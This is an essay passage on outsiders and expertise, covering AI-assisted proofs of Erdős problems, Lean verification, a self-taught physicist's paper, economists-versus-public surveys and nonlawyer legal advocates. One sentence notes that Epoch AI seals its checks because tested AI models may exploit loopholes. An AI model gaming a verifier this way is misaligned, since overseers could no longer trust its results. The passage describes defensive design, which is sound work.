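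Problem 1196 was a real test because mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Each member a has the weight 1/(a log a), and the weights are added up. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are large, the total can't be much more than 1. The best earlier result, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, had lowered the limit to about 1.399. In spring 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro and got back a proof of less than a page. Price gave the model no other information, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

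*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose eight co-authors include Price, Lichtman and Tao, developed the idea. In the paper, a random walk starts at a large number and keeps dividing by primes or powers of primes, with probabilities set by a simple rule. From 12, the walk has a 28% chance of going to 6, a 28% chance of going to 3 and a 44% chance of going to 4. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can land on a primitive set at most once.

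We can picture water flowing down all these walks at once, arranged so that about 1/(a log a) of it passes through each number a. No water passes through two members of the set, so the total weight of the set can't exceed the water available. If every member is larger than some number x, all the water that passes through the set later drops below x, and the amount that drops below x is barely more than 1. Alexeev and colleagues write that mathematicians seem to have overlooked this method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

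Price is hard to place in Collins and Evans's scheme. He added something to number theory, which normally takes contributory expertise, but by his own account he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify what the models give him. He contributed a procedure in which he asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy criticise it, and repeats this until the solution looks workable. Then, with Barreto's help, he finds mathematicians willing to check it.

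These successes don't show how often such attempts work. In January 2026 Tao (2026) pointed out that people who give an open problem to an AI and get nowhere rarely announce it. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded both failures and successes. It showed a success rate of "a percentage point or two" on Erdős problems, mostly on the easy ones. The letters that specialists get probably make outsiders look worse than they are, but unreported failures make them look better.

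For a mathematician deciding what to read, the share of claimed solutions that are right is more useful than the share of attempts that succeed, because many failed attempts produce no claim. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, checked 200 candidate solutions from their own system and found that only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". The researchers were professionals using a strong model, so the figure for hobbyists may be lower. A mathematician who expected an AI-written proof from a stranger to be wrong would usually have been right.

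Bloom's complaint is about the time it takes to check such work. He told Quanta Magazine that people without the mathematical background to verify the results were using AI to write and check papers of 100 to 200 pages. No human had read these papers, he said, and none was going to. Mathematicians can reject a trisection in a minute because a theorem rules it out, but no theorem rules out most of these claims. Some of the papers could be right, but specialists have far too little time to find out which by reading them.

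### Letting a computer check the proof

Professionals have had the same difficulty with each other's work. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a researcher at France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had some problems, which he believed he had fixed, but it eventually grew to more than 500 pages, and more than a decade later mathematicians were still waiting for a complete check.

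A formal proof can be checked regardless of how famous its author is or how well it is written, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. The proof's author writes it in a computer language, usually Lean, and breaks it into steps so basic that a program can check each one. Lean's checker, called the kernel, then accepts or rejects the whole proof.

The research group Epoch AI has to be especially strict because it tests AI models that may find loopholes. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the process, which starts with a statement of each problem in Lean. Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch's own software produced the others, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch then runs the submitted proof in a sealed environment, where a checking program accepts it only if it proves exactly the agreed statement, uses only permitted axioms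 and passes the kernel. Epoch has to trust only the checking software and the problem statement, so the submission can come from anyone.

Such a check can find mistakes that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and another AI tool, Aristotle, translated into Lean. The human authors noticed that one step in the draft was wrong only after Aristotle had finished. They were puzzled because the Lean version had passed. When they translated it back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

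A formal proof doesn't show that the Lean statement matches the original problem, or that the answer matters. A mathematician still has to judge both, as SiliconANGLE points out. For example, without extra conditions, easy and uninteresting families of numbers satisfy Problem 728, and a computer would have accepted a proof about those. People who knew the subject had to work out which question was worth answering.

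Physics World reports a different objection from the mathematician David Bessis. Mathematicians read proofs to learn why something is true, and a person may learn nothing from a proof that only a computer can follow. This is a good reason to want readable proofs as well as formal ones, and people on Bloom's site have been producing them. Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT write up the formal proof of Problem 728 in ordinary mathematics so that more people could follow it. Van Doorn says the proofs he ends up with are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's. But Bessis's objection concerns a proof's value to other people and gives no reason to doubt that the result is correct.

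Until 2026, formal proof was no help to most amateurs, because translating an ordinary proof into Lean took skill and a lot of time. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reported that an AI agent had settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with formal proofs, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In September, Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its models had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Helfgott's theorem was also verified in Lean on November 10.

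The new tools also found mistakes by professionals. Axiom Math, a startup, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but reviewers had missed them.

Some of the largest claims have come with formal proofs. On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from many areas of mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but noted that by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about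 prime numbers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, reports that checking the Lean proof took less than 48 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided who should get the prize.

More Erdős problems have also been resolved. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 576 of the site's 1,221 problems as resolved on October 17, 2026, of which 313 had solutions in Lean. Many of the others are older results, and the figures don't show where AI helped. In August, Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems for Epoch's test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the best of five models solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. By October 29, 17 of the 68 had been solved, counting everyone's attempts, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release.

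These tools give a mathematician a way to handle a 150-page paper from a stranger. The mathematician can decline to read it until the author supplies a Lean proof, then read the statement, which may be only a few lines long, and let the computer check the rest. The proof of a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in OpenAI's release runs to 199 pages, but its Lean statement takes nine lines. The request is fair because it applies equally to a professor. However, producing a Lean proof costs money, which a hobbyist may not have, and a sound argument that nobody has translated into Lean will have to wait.

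### A composer's paper on relativity

Physicists also hear from amateurs with theories, and they have no equivalent of Lean. A computer can check the algebra in a physics paper, but not whether the equations describe anything in nature or whether the result is new and worth publishing. Judging that requires a reader who knows the field, and readers short of time tend to look first at who wrote the paper.

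Brandon Yates composes music for the animated series *Death Battle* and taught himself physics. According to Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics*, in January 2026 he watched an online lecture series by the Canadian physicist Eric Poisson and wrote a computer algebra program to explore junction conditions in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Junction conditions are the rules for joining two regions of space and time along a thin shell, and they determine how much matter and energy the shell must contain. Yates worked with Vaidya spacetimes, which describe the surroundings of a body whose mass changes as it gives off or absorbs radiation, and looked for cases in which the shell's density is zero.

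By March he had a result he thought was new. He spent a few weeks trying to understand it, then a couple more searching the literature and deciding whether someone in his position should submit a paper. The reviewers at the *International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics* asked only for changes to the presentation, and the paper appeared on June 20.

The next day, a physicist who didn't want Retraction Watch to print his full name wrote to the journal. He said Yates appeared to have no formal education in any scientific field, and that this, along with the paper's technical content, strongly indicated that AI had probably generated it. In the passages Retraction Watch quotes from his email, he doesn't point to an error in the physics.

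Yates replied that he had used AI for academic phrasing, formatting and help with a script that verified his calculations, which the journal allows. The journal's co-executive editor, Francesco Bajardi, found no evidence of improper use but said he couldn't be certain. He also called Yates's lack of affiliation and background "clearly suspicious", and the journal ended its inquiry.

Poisson was well placed to judge the paper, since his lectures had inspired it. He saw no sign of major AI involvement and found nothing objectionable. He called the paper a straightforward exercise in applying junction conditions, of no particular interest or novelty.

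Yates seems to have been wrong to think his result was new in any way that mattered to physicists, a mistake a self-taught analyst is likely to make. The physicist who complained was right about Yates's education, but what he inferred from it remains unproved. His suspicion justified reading the paper closely, especially in a year when AI could write convincing mathematics and reviewers had asked for so little. Once a physicist who knew the topic had read it and found nothing wrong, Yates's education was no longer a reason to doubt it.

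Yates has since started taking online courses, with a degree in mind, and is looking for a mentor. He has not found one.

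## Economics: economists against the public

Almost everyone has an opinion about wages, prices and foreign competition, so economists disagree with far more outsiders than physicists do. Many economists blame beginners' mistakes. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, writes in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* that students tend to arrive with the same misconceptions, and that only a fraction of those who learn enough to pass the exam are genuinely convinced. He tried to turn this common complaint into a claim that data could test.

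### The same questions for both groups

In the summer of 1996 the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University asked 1,510 randomly chosen American adults and 250 economists with doctorates the same 37 questions by telephone. Earlier surveys had mostly questioned the two groups separately and in different words, so the wording could have explained any gap between their answers.

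Eighteen of the questions each named a possible reason why the economy was not doing better. People could call it no reason at all (scored 0), a minor reason (1) or a major reason (2). The averages below come from *What Makes People Think like Economists* (Caplan, 2001).

| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 |
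| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Business productivity is growing too slowly | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |

The public scored 17 of the 18 reasons above 1, while the economists scored only five above 1. The two groups differed clearly on 34 of the survey's 37 questions. Petrol prices had jumped that year, and 89% of the economists attributed the rise to supply and demand, while most of the public thought oil companies were trying to increase their profits.

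Caplan argues that the public underrates the benefits of markets, trade with foreigners and producing the same goods with fewer workers, and is too gloomy about the economy.

Anyone can check who is right about foreign aid. It took about 1% of the federal budget, but the average guess in a 1995 survey was 10%. Wittman (2005), in *Reply to Caplan*, points out that the average exaggerates the mistake, because nobody can guess below zero but a few people can guess very high. Even so, economists were right that foreign aid was too small to be holding back the American economy.

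### Are economists just rich, or right-wing?

Critics of the profession said the gap exists because economists have high incomes and secure jobs, and so mistake what suits them for what suits the country. They also said economists are conservative ideologues. Caplan noticed that both explanations can be tested. If wealth explains the gap, rich people who are not economists should agree with economists, and if ideology explains it, conservatives should.

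For each question, he fitted a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors matters to a person's answer when the others stay the same. The factors include whether the person is an economist and their income, job security, age, sex, race, education, party and ideology.

High income hardly mattered. It had a clear effect on only four of the questions where being an economist also had a clear effect, and on three of those richer people thought less like economists. Job security moved people only slightly towards the economists' views. With everything else average, the model predicts that 22.6% of the public would choose supply and demand to explain petrol prices, compared with 17.9% of people with the least secure jobs and 80.8% of economists.

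Ideology did not explain the gap between economists and the public either. Among the economists, 38% were Democrats and 20% were Republicans. Conservatives were closer to economists than liberals were on nine questions and further away on seven. Economists worried less about high profits than the most conservative Republicans did, and less about immigration than the most liberal Democrats. Adjusting for ideology and party slightly widened the gap, according to *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002).

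Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) estimates the beliefs of what he calls the enlightened public, an imaginary group with the average American's income, job security, politics, age, sex and race, but with a doctorate in economics. The more of the gap between economists and the public that self-interest and ideology explained, the closer this group's answers would be to the ordinary public's. Its estimated answers were usually much closer to the economists'. Caplan calculates that self-interest and ideology together explain no more than 20% of the gap, and he attributes the rest to economists' greater knowledge.

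### The step critics reject

The data support the first part of that conclusion much better than the second. Caplan measured two rival explanations and found them weak, but he did not measure knowledge of economics. He inferred its effect from the gap that remained, which also includes the effects of anything else that sets economists apart, such as the kind of person who chooses the subject or the assumptions that graduate school teaches.

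Caplan admits that economists could be wrong for some reason nobody has thought of, but argues that once the two leading explanations for their being wrong have failed, critics have to find another. He adds that psychologists measure errors of judgement against accepted rules of arithmetic or logic, and that experts also decide which of those rules to accept. The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician who tells a trisector that he is wrong can point to Wantzel's proof, whereas a survey of economists shows only that they agree.

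The philosopher David Estlund, who debated Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), thought it hasty to suppose that researchers had found every relevant factor. Undiscovered factors might accompany higher education and do enough harm to outweigh its benefits. He said only that a citizen could reasonably suspect this, not that there was strong reason to believe it.

Caplan estimates that, with other characteristics held at their average, 61.9% of the public and 40.3% of economists would call high taxes a major problem. Postgraduate study in any subject lowers the public's figure to 44.3%, closing about four-fifths of the gap. On petrol prices, the same amount of study closes only about one-seventh of the gap. So the petrol gap may well reflect something economists in particular learn, while the tax gap mostly reflects something educated people share, which could be knowledge or the opinions of the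 people they mix with.

*No-Bullshit Democracy* (Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg, 2023) objects that Caplan treats economists' beliefs as a reasonable picture of the truth. The legal scholar Ilya Somin replied in *A Flawed Attack on "Libertarian Elitism" About Voter Ignorance*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that large gaps between economists and the public remain after controlling for many sources of bias, and that studies comparing better-informed and worse-informed members of the public find similar gaps. This is a fair answer to the claim that bias explains the whole gap, but it doesn't show that knowledge explains all of the remainder.

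Wittman argues that people can disagree with economists without being mistaken. Free trade leaves many voters worse off, so it would be irrational for all of them to support it. This explains people's votes better than their answers to this survey, which mostly asked what was good or bad for the economy as a whole. He also teased Caplan by noting that 94% of donations from people at Harvard in the 2004 presidential campaign went to John Kerry, so if disagreeing with experts is irrational, voting for anyone else was irrational too.

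Some of the questions also had no single correct answer. In *Economics and voter irrationality*, which comments on a draft of Caplan's book, the statistician Andrew Gelman couldn't tell what people meant when they said too many people were on welfare. They might think that claimants are cheating, or that nobody in such a rich country should need welfare.

Caplan himself doesn't defer to economists on everything. According to Overcoming Bias' *How Much Defer To Experts*, the economists Dan Klein and Tyler Cowen complained that his views are unusually far from those of the median economist. He replied that he claims only a presumption in favour of the experts. That is much weaker than the assumption's third claim, that professionals can set outside criticism aside.

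### What economists leave unsaid

Caplan's argument assumes that economists and the public answered the same question. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013), Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales examined whether they had. The University of Chicago regularly asks a panel of economists at leading American universities about policy statements. The panel had 41 members at the time, including Zingales. He and Sapienza simplified the wording of 19 statements and put them to samples of about 1,000 American households.

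The share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of the public by an average of 35 percentage points. When Sapienza and Zingales compared the panel only with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in markets, whose political attitudes resembled the economists', the gap was still 30 points. The gap was 5 points on whether school vouchers would leave most students better off, a question on which 43% of the economists were uncertain. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars, 93% of the economists agreed, compared with 23% of the public.

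The gap was generally larger where economists agreed more with one another. With only 19 questions the pattern is not statistically strong, but Caplan would expect it, since economists should agree most where they know most. Sapienza and Zingales tested that explanation by telling a new sample what the economists thought before asking the question. If people disagreed because they did not know the answer, telling them should have narrowed the gap.

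Telling people what economists thought barely brought the public closer to their views. Support for a carbon tax rose from 23% to 26%, and the share who thought the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had benefited the average American rose from 46% to 51%. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict, which every economist on the panel believed, fell from 55% to 42%.

People also understood more about the choice than economists might have guessed. Seventy per cent expected fuel-economy standards to make cars more expensive.

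The disagreement about the carbon tax depended on whether the government would return the revenue to the public, which the statement did not mention. Suppose a driver buys 500 gallons of petrol a year and a new tax adds 50 cents a gallon. The driver pays $250 more. If the government returns an average of $250 to every driver, the typical driver is no poorer but still saves money by burning less petrol. Economists therefore count the $250 as money that changes hands rather than a cost to society. But if the government keeps the money, the driver may well be better off with a fuel-economy standard.

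Sapienza and Zingales asked people who preferred car fuel-economy standards to a petrol tax whether they would switch if the government promised to offset the tax by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% said yes. Of those who still preferred the standards, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they did not trust experts.

These answers suggest that the people who gave them were not simply ignorant, since they had followed the argument far enough to find its weakest premise. Economists have no special authority on whether a government will keep a tax promise. British Columbia, for example, introduced a carbon tax in 2008 with a legal requirement to return all the revenue through tax cuts, but dropped the requirement in 2017. An economist who assumes that a critic of the tax has misunderstood it will probably explain the economics again, even though the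 critic wants to know who will enforce the refund.

Some of the 51% may simply dislike petrol taxes and have found a respectable reason to oppose them. But Sapienza and Zingales also found that, among the public but not among economists, people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour the carbon tax, even though the statement didn't mention trust.

The two groups may also interpret the same question differently. Among economists on the panel, 92% agreed that the 2009 stimulus package had lowered unemployment, but 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The public's figures were nearly equal, at 46% and 43%. Taken literally, the unemployment question is only about whether the $800 billion created any jobs. Sapienza and Zingales hypothesize that the public took it to be about whether the money was well spent.

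Their conclusion that economists' superior knowledge does not explain the gap goes further than their evidence. Telling people that economists agree does not teach them economics, and someone who has never seen the argument for free trade has little reason to change their mind just because strangers find it convincing. The survey also asked in detail about only a few of the 19 topics.

*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for the professionals' side. About 200 Americans rated their agreement with two economic statements, one about trade with China and one about returning to the gold standard. They then saw how 100 people had answered, and rated the statements again. Some participants were told that the 100 people were economists and others that they were members of the public, although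 the answers were the same. Both groups moved towards the majority. The shift was somewhat larger for economists on both statements, but not reliably so, and a bigger study might have found a difference.

In later experiments, participants first had to explain step by step how something worked, such as the effect of Chinese trade on the American economy. Most people find this harder than they expect. Afterwards, participants did move more towards the economists' views than towards the public's, even when they had explained something unrelated to the economic question. So people ignore economists partly because they overrate their own understanding, much as economists suspect. The experiments changed participants' views by making them notice what they couldn't explain, rather than by giving them more facts, the remedy the deficit model would suggest.

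### Economists as forecasters

If economists know more than the public, they should make better predictions. In *Is the public incompetent* (2008), the philosopher Gerald Gaus granted that economists know slightly better than the public how to achieve a policy goal, but denied that they have much predictive knowledge. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups directly on one narrow task.

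In 2020, researchers asked a sample of German adults whether public spending on schools should rise. One group received no information, a second first learned that the country spent €7,300 per pupil a year, and a third could click to find out. The researchers then described the experiment to 127 economics professors and about 1,000 other adults, and asked both groups to predict the results.

Without any information, 77% of people wanted more spending. Economists had predicted 65% on average and the public 47%. Learning the true figure cut support by 18 points, to 59%. Economists had predicted a fall of 16 points and the public a fall of 6. In the group that could click for the figure, support fell by only 5 points, and the public's prediction of 7 was closer than the economists' 12.

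Although the members of the public were predicting the opinions of people like themselves, the economists did much better. Their advantage seems to come from a general skill at reasoning about numbers and evidence, rather than from knowing more about schools. Those who specialised in the economics of education made almost the same predictions as the others. This comparison is rough, since only about 8% of the 127 economists had published in that field, but earlier research on expert forecasts had found the same. Among the public, 57% said they had relied on gut feeling, and those who reasoned more systematically did better, though not as well as the economists.

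Another group learned before predicting that 78% of people in a similar survey the year before had favoured more spending. The right answer was 77%, but their average prediction was 53%, only 6 points higher than without the hint. People largely ignored a useful number, much as they ignored the economists on the carbon tax, and this time distrust of a promise couldn't explain it. So the public does make plain errors of judgement, though this experiment can't show whether the economists are right about trade or taxes.

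### Trade with China

Economists have been most impatient with outsiders on the subject of trade. Caplan opens the chapter on his survey by quoting Paul Krugman, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on trade. In *Pop Internationalism* (1996), Krugman wrote that "entirely ignorant men" dominated the conventional wisdom about trade. He meant influential commentators more than ordinary voters, but the public agreed with the commentators. In the 1996 survey, people leaned towards the view that trade agreements had cost American jobs, while economists leaned towards the view that they had created some.

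Economists in the 1990s accepted that some workers lose when a rich country imports more from poor ones, as their standard theory implies. But they thought that the losses were modest, and that people who lost factory jobs would soon find other work, if necessary by moving. They had evidence for this. In 1992, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz found that when an American state lost jobs, workers left and its unemployment rate returned to normal within several years.

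China then became a far larger exporter than almost anyone had expected. The share of American spending that went to Chinese goods rose from 0.6% in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which made its access to foreign markets more secure.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the effects of Chinese imports in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared places that had specialised in goods China came to export, such as furniture, with places that had not. Imports might also have risen because Americans wanted more of those goods, so the researchers used China's sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by changes in China.

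They estimated that for every $1,000 of extra Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Few people moved away from the affected places, where unemployment rose, more people left the labour force, and wages fell outside manufacturing too. Government benefits rose by about $58 a head for every $1,000 of imports per worker, but less than a dollar of that came from the federal programme meant for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Economists often defend free trade by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but, as with the carbon tax, that did not mean anyone would pay the compensation.

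In a 2016 review, Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that wages and employment in these places were still depressed a decade after the shock began. With colleagues, they estimated that the shock eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million jobs nationwide from 1999 to 2011.

The public was therefore right to worry about jobs, and right that many of the people who lost them would not recover quickly. The evidence for its belief that trade harmed the whole economy was weaker. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared places with one another, which misses gains shared by everyone, such as cheaper goods. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) used a model of the whole economy and found that China's growth cost about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs but left the country slightly better off overall. In 2012, every economist on the Chicago panel who gave an opinion agreed that trade with China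 made most Americans better off, and nearly all agreed that it hurt some workers in competing industries. Both statements were true, but the economists had underestimated how badly trade would hurt those workers and for how long.

The public's worry also hardly counts as a forecast. In 1996 the public gave high scores to almost every possible problem, including foreign aid, and someone who worries about everything will sometimes be right. Workers in furniture towns had better grounds for worry, because they could see whether people laid off from the most recent plant to close had found work, which economists studying national averages could not see.

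In October 2019 Krugman published *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*. He wrote that in the 1990s he and his colleagues had asked how trade affected broad groups, such as all workers without a degree, and had paid little attention to particular industries and towns, which he called a major mistake. They had also failed to foresee how fast trade would grow. He did not conclude that the country needed tariffs, because he thought the damage had come from the speed of the change and that undoing it quickly would disrupt a new set of communities.

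Some economists think that critics of trade exaggerate the damage. Bradford DeLong of the University of California, Berkeley, who worked in the Treasury while the Clinton administration was pushing NAFTA through, points out that the share of Americans in manufacturing jobs had been falling for decades before competition from China mattered. He attributes most of the decline to technology, which let factories make the same goods with fewer workers, and much of the rest to poor economic policy at home. This is a good answer to politicians who blame trade deals for the loss of American industry, but a weaker one to Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who never claimed that China explained most of the decline. It also does little to address the harm to a town that lost its main employer in five years.

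Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who measured the damage, have also tested a popular remedy. In *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), they and Anne Beck studied the tariffs that President Trump imposed on Chinese and other goods in 2018 and 2019. The tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, and other countries' retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Support for Trump still rose in the places the tariffs protected.

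In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from nearly every country, and for a few weeks the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Hundreds of economists signed a declaration against the policy, including the Nobel laureates James Heckman and Vernon Smith. This time most of the public agreed with them. Pew found in August 2025 that 61% of Americans disapproved of the tariff increases and 38% approved, and polls in early 2026 found similar majorities. In 2002, 50% of Americans had said in the Worldviews survey that tariffs were necessary to protect jobs, and 38% had wanted to get rid of them. But in 2025 nearly all Democrats disapproved and most Republicans approved, so the change may have more to do with what people think of the president than with anything economists have taught them about trade.

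## Law: lay beliefs about the law and the work of nonlawyer advocates

In most US states, it is an offence to advise another person about a legal problem without a law licence, even for free. American lawyers can therefore ask the state to prosecute outsiders who give legal advice, while economists who think the public misunderstands trade can only argue their case.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott explained how occupations come to hold such rights in *The System of Professions* (1988). He saw professions as competing for jurisdiction, a recognised right to define certain problems and decide how to treat them. Each defends its claim by pointing to abstract knowledge that its rivals lack, and presses that claim with the public, in legislatures and courts, and in the workplace. The boundary is usually sharp in law but blurs in the workplace, because assistants pick up much of what the professionals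 know. A paralegal who has prepared hundreds of eviction defences may know more about them than a lawyer who has never handled one, but only the lawyer may advise the tenant.

Tyndall relied on persuasion in his boundary-work for science, but lawyers have rules against the unauthorised practice of law. *Unauthorized Practice* (Engstrom and Knowlton, 2026) reports that Mississippi's Supreme Court counted any "exercise of intelligent choice" in advising people of their legal rights as legal practice. It also reports that in 1961 Arizona's highest court included in its definition whatever lawyers customarily do from day to day, so lawyers' own habits set the limits of their monopoly. According to Rhode and Ricca (2014), a form-processing service may type a customer's form but may not tell the customer where and when to file it, or correct an obvious mistake.

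In most states, a nurse practitioner can diagnose and treat patients without a doctor's supervision, but a paralegal must work under a lawyer.

### What people think the law says

Lawyers are right that many people misunderstand the law, even on matters that affect them directly. Under employment at will, the rule in most of the United States, a private employer can fire a worker who has no fixed-term contract for any reason or none, apart from a few reasons the law forbids, such as race. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended this rule partly by arguing that workers know what they are agreeing to.

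Pauline Kim, a law professor, tested that claim in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information* (1997). She surveyed 337 people who were filing for unemployment benefits, and so had a recent reason to wonder about their rights. She described eight firings, ruled out any contract or illegal discrimination, and asked whether each was lawful.

Most respondents correctly said that an employer could fire someone for poor work or because there was no work to do. But 89% thought it was illegal to fire someone out of personal dislike, 87% thought it was illegal to do so over a theft that the worker could prove never happened, and 82% thought it was illegal to do so to hire someone cheaper. All three were legal in Missouri. Excluding the questions about poor work and lack of work, respondents got an average of 40% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did worse than chance because they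 mistakenly believed that an employer needs a good reason to fire someone.

When Kim added that the company's manual reserved the right to fire anyone at any time, with or without cause, respondents' answers changed little, and 63% still thought that firing a worker to hire someone cheaper was illegal. *Norms, learning, and law* (Kim, 1999) found very similar answers in New York and California.

Like the Belgian GPs who overrated their patients' health literacy, Epstein had assumed that laypeople knew more than they did. The workers believed that an employer needs a good reason to fire someone, which is the rule in Montana, in most union contracts and in many industrial countries outside the United States. A worker who says "they can't do that" is wrong about Missouri law, but may still have a good argument about what the law should be.

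People seem to guess at what the criminal law says in a similar way. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, surveyed 203 university employees in four states, each with at least one law that differed from the law in most other states. The respondents read four short stories and said whether their own state would punish the person in each.

| Story | State with the unusual law | Its law | Expected punishment there | Expected punishment in the other states |
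|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by leaves a mugging victim unconscious in the street | Wisconsin | A crime | 36% | 39% |
| Someone does not report a friend who has committed a felony | South Dakota | A crime | 80% | 76% |
| Someone kills an attacker when he could safely have driven away | North Dakota and Wisconsin | A crime | 79% | 71% |
| An owner kills a fleeing burglar to recover his property | Texas | Legal | 49% | 77% |

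In three of the four cases, living under the unusual law made no clear difference to what people thought the law was. Texans differed from the rest, but about half still got their own law wrong. The respondents had lived in their states for 28 years on average, and neither longer residence nor more education consistently made their answers more accurate. Their guesses about the law followed their opinions about what punishment the person deserved. Darley and colleagues suspect that in Texas, too, public opinion shaped the law rather than the other way round.

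The study shows people's knowledge of the law at its worst, because it deliberately picked laws that differ between states. People who rely on their conscience will get the right answer about burglary. But relying on conscience feels the same whether or not the law agrees with it, so people have little warning that they are guessing.

### Advocates without law degrees

In *Legal Advocacy* (1998), the political scientist Herbert Kritzer examined whether experienced nonlawyers handle cases worse than lawyers do, a question that surveys of the public can't answer. He studied both groups in appeals over unemployment benefits, taxes and Social Security disability payments, and in arbitration of workplace grievances. He observed the work, compared outcomes and surveyed participants.

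*Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) summarises an earlier study of advocacy in four settings. Nonlawyers were effective in three of them. In one setting, specialist lawyers did slightly better than specialist nonlawyers, and in another, specialist nonlawyers did better than lawyers who did not specialise. Long experience of the particular kind of hearing mattered more than formal legal training.

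Moorhead and colleagues could test this on a larger scale because England and Wales have no general ban on nonlawyers giving legal advice. From 1997 to 1999 they followed 143 organisations that the government paid to advise people who could not afford a lawyer. Of these, 43 were not-for-profit agencies staffed almost entirely by nonlawyers, and nearly all the rest were solicitors' firms. They analysed 82,705 closed cases, looking most closely at welfare benefits, debt, housing and employment.

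Seven experienced solicitors marked a sample of 718 files. They rated 41% of the nonlawyers' files above the basic standard of competence, compared with 24% of the solicitors' files. About a quarter of each group's files fell below it. In welfare benefits cases, a solicitor was about a quarter as likely as a nonlawyer agency to win the client money, after adjusting for differences between the cases. In employment cases, a solicitor was about half as likely, and the results in housing cases were mixed.

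The nonlawyers charged about £5 an hour less than the lawyers but spent around two and a half hours longer on each case, so their cases cost roughly twice as much. Their contracts paid them for hours worked, which gave them a reason to work more slowly. Their work was still better after Moorhead and colleagues adjusted for the time spent.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody assigned clients to solicitors or agencies at random, and charity staff may try harder for reasons unrelated to training. The markers could also see which kind of organisation had produced each file. All seven were solicitors and might have favoured their own profession, but they had also worked in the not-for-profit sector.

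Two other findings favour the lawyers. Moorhead and colleagues sent actors to ask for help with invented problems, and the agencies' first advice, which often came from volunteers, raised more concerns than the solicitors' did, though there were too few visits for the difference to be reliable. In debt cases, solicitors disputed whether the client owed the money 48% of the time. Nonlawyers did so 11% of the time and mostly negotiated lower payments. That may have been the better approach for someone with six creditors, and nonlawyers had no general right to take a case to court. But some clients may have paid debts that a solicitor would have got rid of, and they would have had no way of knowing.

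### Knowing the law and knowing the courthouse

Nonlawyers' results in these studies suggest that lawyers' advantage doesn't come mainly from what law school teaches. The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur examined where it comes from in a 2015 meta-analysis of 17 studies covering about 18,000 civil cases. People with lawyers did far better than people who represented themselves, a difference Sandefur called "spectacular".

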